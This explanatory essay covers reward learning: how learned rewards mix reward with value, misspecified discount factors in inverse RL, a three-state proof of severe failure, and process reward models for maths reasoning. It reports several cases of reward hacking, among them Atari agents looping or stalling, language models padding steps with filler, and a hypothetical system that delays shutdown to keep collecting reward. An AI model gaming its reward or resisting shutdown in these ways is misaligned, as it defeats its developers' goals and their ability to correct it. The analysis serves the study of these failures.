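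g(s) = r(s) + ((γ − γ̂)/γ̂) × V(s)

This also follows from Cao and colleagues' theorem, and it is the same kind of mixture that comparisons of segments produce. After rescaling, the weight on value is

β = 1 − γ̂/γ

If a demonstrator looks about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) and the learner assumes 10 (γ̂ = 0.9), β is 0.09. That is larger than the 0.059 that 25-step segments gave on the ladder, and either value is enough to keep an agent with γ = 0.99 on the top rung. The restriction to states therefore removes the ambiguity from shaping, but the single answer the learner reaches may still be wrong.

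### Why a shorter horizon often imitates better

One might conclude that the learner should always use the demonstrator's true discount factor if it is known. Xu and colleagues found that a lower one often produces better imitation, especially with little data. They tested two IRL methods on four kinds of grid world:

- *Gridworld-simple* has 10 × 10 cells, four of which are goals worth 1 each.
- *Gridworld-hard* has 15 × 15 cells and six such goals.
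- *Objectworld-linear* has 10 × 10 cells and ten coloured objects, which give a reward of 3 or 1 depending on their colour.
- *Objectworld-nonlinear* has the same layout, but a cell's reward is 1, −1 or 0 depending on which colours are nearby.

In all four, the expert could choose from nine actions in each cell, and each move had a 10% chance of being random. The first method, linear programming IRL, looks for a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin. The expert's discount factor for this method was 0.99. The second, maximum entropy IRL, used a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, and the expert's horizon was 20 steps. For each method, the researchers varied the horizon that the learner assumed and counted the cells in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert.

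The best assumed horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks, for both methods and for every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of errors typically fell as the assumed horizon grew, then rose sharply. With many demonstrations, linear programming IRL made few errors even at the shortest horizons, because it could copy the expert cell by cell.

The best horizon was long when data were very scarce, then dropped steeply and rose again as more data came in. A long horizon worked best with very little data because looking ahead let the learner guess what the expert would do in nearby cells it had not seen.

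Xu and colleagues explain these results by overfitting. In their account, a longer horizon lets the learner explain the same demonstrations with more policies, so it is more likely to pick one that fits the observed cells by chance and fails elsewhere. They prove a bound on the reward that the learner's policy loses compared with the expert's. For rewards between 0 and R_max, N observed actions, S states and Π possible policies, it is

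(2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²) × √(log(SΠ/(2δ))/(2N)) + R_max × (γ − γ̂)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ̂))

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term grows with γ̂ and the second shrinks, so something in between should be best.

The bound gives weaker support than the experiments do. With γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 R_max, while no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. In the appendix to their full version, Xu and colleagues also derive an error threshold that grows with the square root of N, whereas the theorem requires one that shrinks. The claim that short horizons allow fewer policies assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. But a learner that can assign any reward to any action can explain every policy with γ̂ = 0 by rewarding whatever the expert does.

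An engineer may be able to choose the discount factor by cross-validation, without the theorem. Xu and colleagues learned a reward from 80% of the demonstrations with each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the expert's actions, and better than those learned with the true discount factor.

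But these experiments measured agreement with the expert's actions, not whether the learned reward was correct. The policies also planned with the same short horizon the learner had assumed, and in that case value in the reward does no harm. Cross-validation selects the discount factor that best predicts behaviour, but with plenty of data from one demonstrator, wrong discount factors can predict it as well as the right one. The shorter horizon is a sensible choice for an engineer who wants to copy the expert in the same environment, but it may be a poor one for training a more far-sighted agent or using the reward elsewhere.

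### Several demonstrators with unknown horizons

People who share a goal often differ in how far ahead they look. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of doctors taking patients off ventilators. A doctor who weans patients more aggressively may want the same outcome as a cautious colleague but give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. Demonstrations from two doctors with known discount factors could be enough to determine the reward, but nobody knows a doctor's discount factor in advance.

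Yao and colleagues studied what happens if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors for a group of noisy experts. If the environment meets a certain condition, either no reward explains all the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be wrong. More experts make it harder for a wrong reward to fit, because each one adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state.

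The researchers tested this in three small environments. In one, the experts could choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In another, they had to risk falling off a cliff to get a large reward. The third was a toy example in which larger rewards were less certain. In each environment, the researchers tried about a million combinations of discount factors for three experts, and a reward could fit only with the true combination.

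With two experts in the toy environment, every combination of horizons tested had a reward that fitted the experts' behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. A perfect fit to two experts is therefore no evidence that the learner has the right horizons or the right reward.

Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that learn the discount factors along with the reward. In the toy environment, one of them estimated discount factors of roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. These values were wrong, but they ranked the experts correctly from least to most patient. The learned rewards mostly worked well on new tasks. But the environments were tiny, and the experts followed the assumed model exactly. They also shared one reward, whereas real doctors may differ in their goals as well as in their patience.

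### Long-term plans

So far, the learner has observed the demonstrator's whole policy, or at least a fair sample of it. Real records of people's behaviour are often short. In a post on how IRL fails when its model of people is wrong, Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services hold many brief snapshots of different people but few long records of one person. If two people do different things, they may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan, and the learner can't tell which from snapshots.

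Even long records of behavior can leave out the goal. A student might spend most evenings reading course notes online, then take an exam and get an internship offline. A reward learner that observes only the online activity has plenty of data on the reading but little on its purpose.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe a problem that remains when the record is complete. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if its details are slightly wrong and it misses two days, it scores worse. On the ladder, a model in which the demonstrator likes climbing predicts ten of the eleven actions needed to fetch the key and misses the only one with a reward.

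This makes long plans difficult for a learner trained only to predict actions. As a plan gets longer, a smaller share of its actions reveal its purpose, and a goal-based model has more chances to make a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right.

Steinhardt and Evans also consider the objection that a model that captures a person's goal should predict the details of their behaviour better, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because simpler models have sometimes done better. Their example is language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted text better than models based on grammatical trees.

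In an introductory note to the post, Rohin Shah, who edited the series it appeared in, adds that short records would not be a problem if the learner had a person's entire policy. The results on identifiability only partly support this, because even with the entire policy, the learner could not resolve the ambiguity from shaping or tell how far ahead the person looks.

People may not discount the future at a constant rate. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person in Alice's position would do it on the first day or never. The researchers ran IRL on her choices with two models. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did the work,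 it attributed all her choices to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started.

The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give special weight to the immediate present and so keep putting things off. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Both models used the same nine days of data, so their results differed only because they made different assumptions about how she thinks about the future.

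## When the mixture makes an agent behave badly

A learned reward can have some value mixed in when raters look past the end of a clip or when the learner assumes too short a horizon. On the ladder, this mixture stops an agent from fetching the key once the weight on value exceeds 1 − γ. Marklund and colleagues designed a simpler environment, with three states, in which an arbitrarily small weight on value can make the agent behave badly.

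### The degree of conflation

In their definition, a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β)r(s) + βV*(s), for every state s

The weight β, called the *degree of conflation*, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When β = 1, the learned reward is the value function, as it is when people compare single steps from a shared start. The constants c and k rescale and shift the learned reward, which does not change the best policy in a task without an end. Only one β fits a given learned reward, unless V* is a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

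Here V* is the average-reward value, meaning the expected total of rewards in excess of the optimal average. Because V* adds up rewards over many steps, it often differs between states by much more than r does. Value can therefore outweigh reward in the mixture even when β is only 0.1.

### Three states

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. There, it can stay or try to move to an *instrumental state*, where the reward is −1. Each attempt succeeds with probability ε. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the *goal*, where the reward is M. One step after reaching the goal, it returns to the common state whatever it does. The common state is like the way to the ladder, the instrumental state like the top rung, and the goal like the key.

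Suppose that M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. In general, this average is

r* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

An agent that stays in the common state averages 0, and one that stays in the instrumental state averages −1. Marklund and colleagues call a policy that averages −1 severely misaligned because no policy can do worse.

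The values follow from the equation

V*(s) = r(s) − r* + expected V*(s′)

where s′ is the next state under the best policy. The goal leads to the common state, so it is worth M − r* more than the common state, or 18.9. The instrumental state leads to the goal and is worth 1 + r* less, or 2.1 less. The instrumental state is therefore worth 16.8 more than the common state, although its reward is lower by 1.

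The table shows how the mixture affects an agent that maximises its average learned reward. The learned rewards are shifted so that the common state's reward is always 0.

| β | Learned reward, instrumental state | Learned reward, goal | Average for always moving | Average for staying in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.9 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
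| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.8 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 |

With β = 0.1, the agent still behaves perfectly. With β = 0.2, it goes to the instrumental state and stays there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step. The goal's learned reward has hardly changed, but the agent can collect it only once every 17 steps, while it can collect the instrumental state's learned reward of 2.55 at every step.

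### The exact threshold

Write r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ for the learned rewards of the common state, the instrumental state and the goal. An agent that always moves averages (r̂₁ + εr̂₂ + εr̂₃)/(1 + 2ε), and one that stays in the instrumental state averages r̂₂. Staying is better if

r̂₂ − r̂₁ > ε(r̂₃ − r̂₂)

Lemma 4 in Marklund and colleagues' appendix gives this condition in an equivalent form. It also requires r̂₂ to exceed r̂₁, because otherwise the agent would stay in the common state. For a mixture of r and V*, the first condition implies the second, since r and V* are both higher at the goal than at the common state.

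The paper does not give the exact β at which the agent's behaviour changes, but one can work it out by putting the mixture into the lemma. Moving everything to the left-hand side gives r̂₂ − r̂₁ − ε(r̂₃ − r̂₂). For r alone, this equals −(1 + ε + εM). For V* alone, it equals [(1 − ε²)M − (1 + ε + ε²)]/(1 + 2ε). When the second is positive, the agent stays in the instrumental state if

β/(1 − β) > (1 + 2ε)(1 + ε + εM) / [(1 − ε²)M − (1 + ε + ε²)]

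| M | ε | Average wait in the common state | Threshold for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 15 steps | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1/15 | 15 steps | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.002 |

For large M and small ε, the threshold is close to 1/M + ε, so a bigger prize cannot lower it below about ε, and a longer wait cannot lower it below about 1/M. On the ladder, 25-step segments gave a weight of 0.059, which would be harmless here in the first row of the table but disastrous in the fourth.

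### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues covers the general case. For any positive degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, an agent that maximises a learned reward with at least that degree of conflation has a true average of −1.

The proof follows the steps above by finding r*, using the value equation to get the differences in V*, mixing them with the differences in r, and checking the conditions of Lemma 4. If β ≥ β₀, it is enough that ε < β₀/3 and M > 9/β₀². These bounds are convenient for the proof but far from tight. For β₀ = 0.1, they require M to exceed 900, while the exact formula with ε = 0.033 requires only about 16.

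The theorem shows that for each degree of conflation, there is an environment in which that degree is harmful. It does not show that even a trace of value ruins any given task. In each version of the environment, an agent behaves perfectly if its degree of conflation is below the threshold and as badly as possible if it is above.

Theorem 3 covers the case β = 1. If people compare single steps under the conditions of Theorem 2 and their estimate of value is V*, the agent stays in the instrumental state for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

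M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

This is also the condition for the denominator of the threshold formula to be positive. For ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed 1.08. The goal is worth fetching only if M is above 1, so when ε is small, the theorem covers nearly every version in which the goal is worth fetching.

### A picture of the possible policies

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. Over a long run, the fractions of time a policy spends in the three states add up to 1, so they define a point in an equilateral triangle. The bottom left corner represents the common state, the bottom right corner the instrumental state, and the top corner the goal. A policy that spends most of its time in one state lies near that state's corner.

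No policy can reach most of this triangle. With ε = 1/15, a policy can spend at most 1/17 of its time at the goal, so the possible policies form a thin triangle along the bottom edge. Two of its corners are the policy that stays in the common state and the policy that stays in the instrumental state. The third, a little above the bottom edge, is the policy that always moves.

The average reward increases steadily in one direction across the picture, and the best policy is the corner that lies farthest in that direction. With M = 20, the direction for the true reward is about 2.4° left of straight up, and the direction for V* is about 54° to the right. The corner for always moving remains the best until the direction is about 3.2° to the right, where it is perpendicular to the edge between that corner and the instrumental corner. The direction of a learned reward therefore has to turn only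 5.6° towards V* before the agent switches to the instrumental corner, which is the worst one. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a turn of about 1° is enough.

### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

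We can test the second condition by changing one rule. Suppose that choosing "stay" in the instrumental state sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy never used this action, so V* doesn't change, and neither does the learned reward for any β. But the agent can no longer collect the instrumental state's reward at every step. Even with β = 1, falling back gives an average of 16.8/16, or about 1.05, while going on to the goal gives 2.10, so the agent goes on to the goal whatever the degree of conflation.

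Removing the first condition also prevents the bad behavior. If the agent could stay at the goal and earn M at every step, the goal would have both the highest reward and the highest value. It would then score highest under any mixture of the two, so the agent would go there and stay.

To use the first of these changes, a designer would have to apply it to every valuable state where an agent can linger. If only the top rung of the ladder gave way under an agent that failed to jump, the agent could still wait on the rung below, which is almost as valuable. Large environments have many such states, so the second condition is probably easy to meet. Tasks that people need done repeatedly, with a prompt reward each time, are less likely to meet the first condition.

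### Rewards that people wrote by hand

This problem is older than reward learning. Sutton and Barto warned in their 1998 reinforcement learning textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without reaching the real goal.

Marklund and colleagues give two examples. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the designers wanted the agent to complete laps as quickly as possible and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. The other example is the simulated cyclist that rode in circles.

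These cases show the mechanism more clearly than any learned reward does, because the designers knew exactly what they had rewarded and there were no raters to make mistakes. However, the cyclist does not fit the definition of conflation, because its bonus depended on its direction of travel rather than its position, so the reward was not a weighted average of r and V* in each state.

### The agent on the ladder

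The best-known case with a learned reward comes from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In their full schedule, the reward model learned from 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips, spread over 50 million steps of play. In most runs, a program picked the clip with more reward from the game itself. In a smaller set of runs, contractors compared the clips instead.

The researchers then tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent from scratch without further feedback. For each game, they froze the model from the best run. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

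One video of these failures shows the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learned reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign that the model had mixed reward with value. Van Roy gives the same explanation.

The game roughly meets the two conditions. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), a player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to get the first key. An agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Standing on a ladder is easy by comparison. The game has a series of chambers with more to collect after the key, and Ibarz and colleagues ran one game into the next, so the key eventually came back, though it was still rare. Marklund and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that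 the game ends after the key and the agent can earn nothing more.

It is less clear where the reward for the ladder came from. Ibarz and colleagues chose each frozen model from several runs, but they had only one run with human raters for each game and schedule. The frozen models were therefore almost certainly trained on feedback from the program, which did not predict what would happen after a clip. The theorem about people who choose by bootstrapped return cannot explain this agent's behaviour.

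Value could still have entered the learned reward in at least two other ways. One is poor credit assignment within the clip, since the climb usually comes just before the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the game's rewards less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they explain that agents can exploit imprecisely timed rewards. The other is the automatic comparisons in some runs, which always favoured the expert, so an expert clip that showed only climbing would win without containing any reward. The program also penalised the end of a game, and an agent on a ladder avoids that penalty. That could explain why the agent stays on the ladder, but not why the learned reward is high there.

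The *Private Eye* agent walks left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps towards the suspect and misses. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit for almost catching the suspect, which they treat as separate from conflation. A near miss looks like a catch, so a reward model that takes screens as input can confuse the two even if a near miss never leads to a catch.

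### Whether continuing feedback corrected the failures

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits of this kind only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, the program compared new clips after every 100,000 steps, and the model learned from these comparisons. When an agent began to exploit the learned reward, its behavior soon appeared in the clips. Its score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors, but the exploit did not last.

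This correction works well when the program that judges the clips counts only the reward inside each one. It scores a clip on the top rung and a clip on the ground as a tie, so the model eventually has to assign the same reward to both places.

A rater who thinks ahead may always prefer the clip that shows the agent on the top rung, because the agent is closer to the key there. More comparisons would then confirm the reward for the top rung. That reward would fall only if raters noticed that this agent never jumps and lowered their expectations of what it would do next. Continuing feedback can therefore correct the learner's errors more reliably than errors that come from the raters' expectations.

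The runs with human raters suggest that this distinction matters in practice. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Feedback continued throughout these runs, but people compared new clips only about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds of training.

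Agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the program's comparisons in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so an agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. This is the Atari case closest to the theory, because hitting the ball is a means to scoring that the agent could repeat often, and rewarding it led the agent to sacrifice the real goal.

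| Game | Judge | What the agent did | Does conflation explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, frozen model | Almost certainly the program | Stayed on the ladder | Partly: the ladder had a high learned reward, but not because the judge looked ahead |
| *Private Eye*, frozen model | Almost certainly the program | Paced below the window | Probably not: near misses resemble catches |
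| *Pong* and *Breakout* | People | Sometimes dropped the ball for an easy hit | Yes, fairly well |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | People | Played passively | Unclear: raters punished deaths, which the game does not, and some labels were wrong |
| *Seaquest* | Program | Never surfaced | No: the penalty for losing was too small to offset extra time spent shooting |

People's tendency to reward progress was not always harmful. In *Beamrider*, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the program's comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues think this is probably because the raters implicitly shaped the reward.

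### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues use two hypothetical cases to show how the problem could matter outside games. The first is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks over and over. In exposure therapy, a therapist asks patients to face a thought that triggers a compulsion and to resist acting on it, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer.

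Suppose engineers learn a reward for an AI therapist from choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions. A short period of resistance is a sign of progress, so it may receive reward. A cure ends the treatment, so no further reward follows. If the learned reward is 100 for a cure and 5 for each session in which the patient resists for a minute, 21 sessions without further progress earn more than a cure. The AI therapist could then keep asking for one-minute exercises and never move on to longer ones.

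Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-intentioned provider would notice this and correct it. They worry that the system would then find another intermediate step to repeat, which would need its own correction. The example also depends on the system planning over a whole course of treatment. A system that maximised each session's reward separately would gain nothing by delaying the cure.

The second case concerns shutdown. A familiar argument is that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Marklund and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which the person wants the system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have value, so the system receives conflated reward for taking them. It may stay on to keep collecting this reward.

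They describe such a system as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems too strong, because staying on is still a means of collecting more reward for preparing to shut down. The example does fit the two conditions, since a system can shut down only once but can prepare for it indefinitely. Neither case comes with an experiment.

### How far the argument reaches

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work, so the two conditions are an informal guide to where the problem may occur. They also consider their definition of conflation too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

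The second limitation is less serious than it sounds, because Lemma 4 depends only on the learned rewards of the three states and does not require a mixture. If the common state has a learned reward of 0, the agent stays in the instrumental state whenever that state's learned reward is more than ε/(1 + ε) of the goal's. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 1%, whether the instrumental state's learned reward came from people's expectations, poor credit assignment or noise. An agent that gets stuck in this way is therefore not in itself evidence of conflation.

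The theorems show that the agent selects the worst policy available, but how severe the failure is depends on the task. In the example, the worst possible average is −1 because Marklund and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 for the instrumental state. An agent stuck on a ladder wastes its time, while one stuck in a dangerous or expensive state could do serious damage.

Marklund and colleagues present their example as a refutation of the hope that rewarding what people value leads an agent to do the task as a person would. The example shows that conflating reward and value can do harm, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The theorems also compare agents that have already found the best policy for their reward, so they don't account for shaped rewards often helping agents learn faster. In a game where random play earns a reward once in half a million steps, an agent trained on the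 true reward alone may never find the key. An agent that climbs the ladder and stops also earns nothing, but it gets closer. Faster learning is therefore a reason to reward progress, but potential-based shaping can provide the same guidance without the incentive to stop.

In their follow-up, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, are benign. They then ask when a reward that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes would lead a very capable agent to catastrophe. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

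The new theorem does not extend the earlier ones. Its basic version assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other, so the errors in the reward have no particular pattern, whereas conflation systematically favours states that lead to something good. In both papers, the harm comes from the agent's competence. In the three-state environment with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that chooses between "move" and "stay" by coin flip has a true average of 18/33, or about 0.55, while an agent that perfectly maximises a learned reward with β = 0.2 has a true average of −1.

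One remedy that Marklund and colleagues discuss in the 2026 paper is to limit what the agent can do, and it can work here too. With β = 0.2, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.92, which looks no more than about 13 steps ahead, still goes to the goal. The goal's learned reward of 19.8 is worth more to it than a short stay in the instrumental state at 2.55 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent stays in the instrumental state. But a short-sighted agent is of little use for tasks that require long plans. The other remedy is to keep updating the reward while the agent acts, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

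Some recent failures of reward models have nothing to do with value. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI had created a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. People do not expect mentioning goblins to lead to anything good later, so even perfectly separating reward from value would not have prevented this. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an account of a model that its developers deliberately trained in exploitable environments, acknowledges that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking.

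## Language models judged by response, by step and over long tasks

Chatbot developers use the same logistic model that researchers used for Atari clips to learn scores from people's comparisons. A score can apply to a whole response, a single reasoning step or a single token (a word or part of a word). All three kinds of score can contain value. Whether this does harm depends mainly on whether training adds up the scores.

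### One response at a time

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far and the action is the chatbot's next response. Knox and colleagues use these terms to describe how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT and ChatGPT. People rank n responses to the same prompt, and each ranking becomes (n² − n)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of four responses gives six. Each comparison is between two segments that are one step long and start in the same state.

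The result for single steps from a shared start therefore applies. Raters see the response but not the user's reply, so if they think ahead, they must judge by what they expect to follow. If their expectations are right, the learned score is Q*(s, a) + c(s), where c(s) can be any number that depends only on the conversation so far.

This function kept the agent on the top rung of the ladder when it was used as a reward to add up over time. But standard language model training does not add up scores over a conversation. It treats each response as a separate task and maximises that response's score, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. The constant c(s) therefore does not affect which response is best.

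Having value in the score is even useful here. A clarifying question may be worth nothing in itself, so a chatbot that maximised only the immediate true reward would have no reason to ask one. If raters credit the question for what it leads to, the chatbot can learn to ask it without planning ahead. Some researchers propose deliberately training chatbots this way, with raters who consider later consequences and a chatbot that maximises only its immediate score.

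Knox and colleagues think something like this explains why the method works. Its developers assumed that people choose by partial return and, without giving a reason, trained with a discount factor of 0. With one-step segments, the discount factor doesn't affect the reward the partial return model learns, although it usually affects which policy is best for that reward. If people choose by regret, the same code learns the advantage, and the best response is the same for any discount factor. The idea that raters choose by regret is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from the delivery game, where people judged a van's route.

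In some tasks, reward and value are the same. When a user asks for a summary and then leaves, the response is the whole episode, so there is no later reward to count.

A person judging a chatbot's response sees only the finished text, so from their point of view the whole response is a single action. Chatbots write one token at a time, which can make a response look like a long trajectory, and Knox and colleagues call this a common source of confusion. The training algorithm does treat the tokens as a sequence, with a reward of 0 until the last one.

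### The same score over a conversation

Developers might want to train a chatbot on whole conversations so that it can learn from how they turn out, and the constant c(s) would then matter.

Suppose a user wants to fix a printer. A working printer is worth 1 to the user, and each turn of the conversation subtracts 0.1. The chatbot could give the solution immediately or ask an unnecessary question first. The table shows the chatbot's reward under different scores, without discounting.

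| Score | Question | Solution | Total for solution at once | Total for ten questions, then solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Action value Q* | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| Advantage A* | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A* + 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The solution has the higher score in every row, so a chatbot that maximises each response's score separately gives the solution immediately. A chatbot that maximises the total of Q*, or of A* + 0.2, keeps asking questions.

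A negative constant can instead make the chatbot give up early, just as it sent the treasure-hunting robot into the pit.

Knox and colleagues observed these effects in grid worlds, not in conversations. Their remedy of letting segments continue past the end of an episode would not work with standard chatbot data, because two one-step segments from the same prompt contain the same constant, which cancels when they are compared. Developers would need comparisons that span several turns or different conversations.

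Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a true reward from such data. This is difficult for language models because the learner has to estimate the optimal advantages for its current reward function, and that function changes at every training iteration.

### Step scores that estimate value

Language models often solve a maths problem by writing out a series of steps. A *process reward model* scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Whether a process reward model estimates reward, as its name suggests, depends on how its developers label the steps it learns from.

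One way is to ask people whether each step is correct. A cheaper way is to let a language model finish the partial solution several times and check the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas for K attempts:

soft label = number of attempts with the correct answer / K

hard label = 1 if any attempt has the correct answer, otherwise 0

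If a correct final answer is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the soft label estimates value, which is the expected return from the partial solution onward under the policy of the model that finishes it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also argues that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, but that sampled completions essentially turn it into a value model, which predicts future success.

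The hard label estimates the value for a stronger policy, one that gets K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

With K = 8, a partial solution that the model completes correctly only one time in five gets the label "correct" 83% of the time.

### Adding up scores or adding up changes

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. It could write three useful steps, which raise the chance to 60%, 80% and then 100%. It could also restate the question ten times after the first step, which leaves the chance at 60%. Or it could restate the question ten times and then give a wrong answer.

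| Solution | Step scores | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Padded and correct | 0.6 eleven times, 0.8, 1 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.6 eleven times, 0 | 6.6 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the model's reward is the sum of the scores, the padded wrong solution gets a higher reward than the short correct one. Each time the model restates the question, it receives the value of its current position again, just as it would by waiting on the top rung.

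The change in the score is 0 for a step that makes no difference. Over a complete solution, the changes add up to the last score minus the chance of a correct answer at the start. That chance is the same for every solution to the problem, so the sum ranks solutions by whether the answer is correct.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. The advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best, while action values can lead to worse policies. As with shaping, this works because the advantage is the true reward plus the change in that policy's value, and over a complete solution these changes add up to the same amount whatever the model writes. Developers can therefore use a policy that is far from optimal to finish the partial solutions, as long as they reward the changes in its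 chance of success.

### What happened when researchers summed the scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the scores given to its reasoning steps. Training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

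The language model learned to write a plan and stop before solving the problem. The process reward model gave high scores to opening steps that set out an approach and negative scores to calculation mistakes, so training on the sum of these scores made the opening steps more likely and the incorrect calculations less likely.

Cheng and colleagues trained this scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels that record whether each step is correct, so it did not estimate value. Their result is evidence that summing step scores is dangerous, but not that value was the cause. It resembles the experiment with virtual dogs, in which people gave treats for correct steps and unintentionally gave the dogs a net reward for walking in circles.

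Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) did use value estimates in an earlier experiment, reported in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They labelled each step with eight sampled completions, using the hard label. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji.

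On one problem about a number sequence, the model received a total score of 146, although no step can score more than 1. Its first steps were generic phrases such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9. The later filler steps scored much lower, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the examples that Gao and colleagues show, but they still increased the total because scores are never negative.

Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer five times the weight of a step score. With that weighting, the short correct solution in the example above scores 7.4, but a wrong solution that restates the question twelve times scores 7.8. A larger bonus for correct answers would only increase the padding needed for a wrong solution to score higher.

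They tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces positive results with 0:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then receive 0 and only poor ones are penalized, so the model cannot gain by adding more steps. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The final step gets nothing, because the reward for a correct answer covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score.

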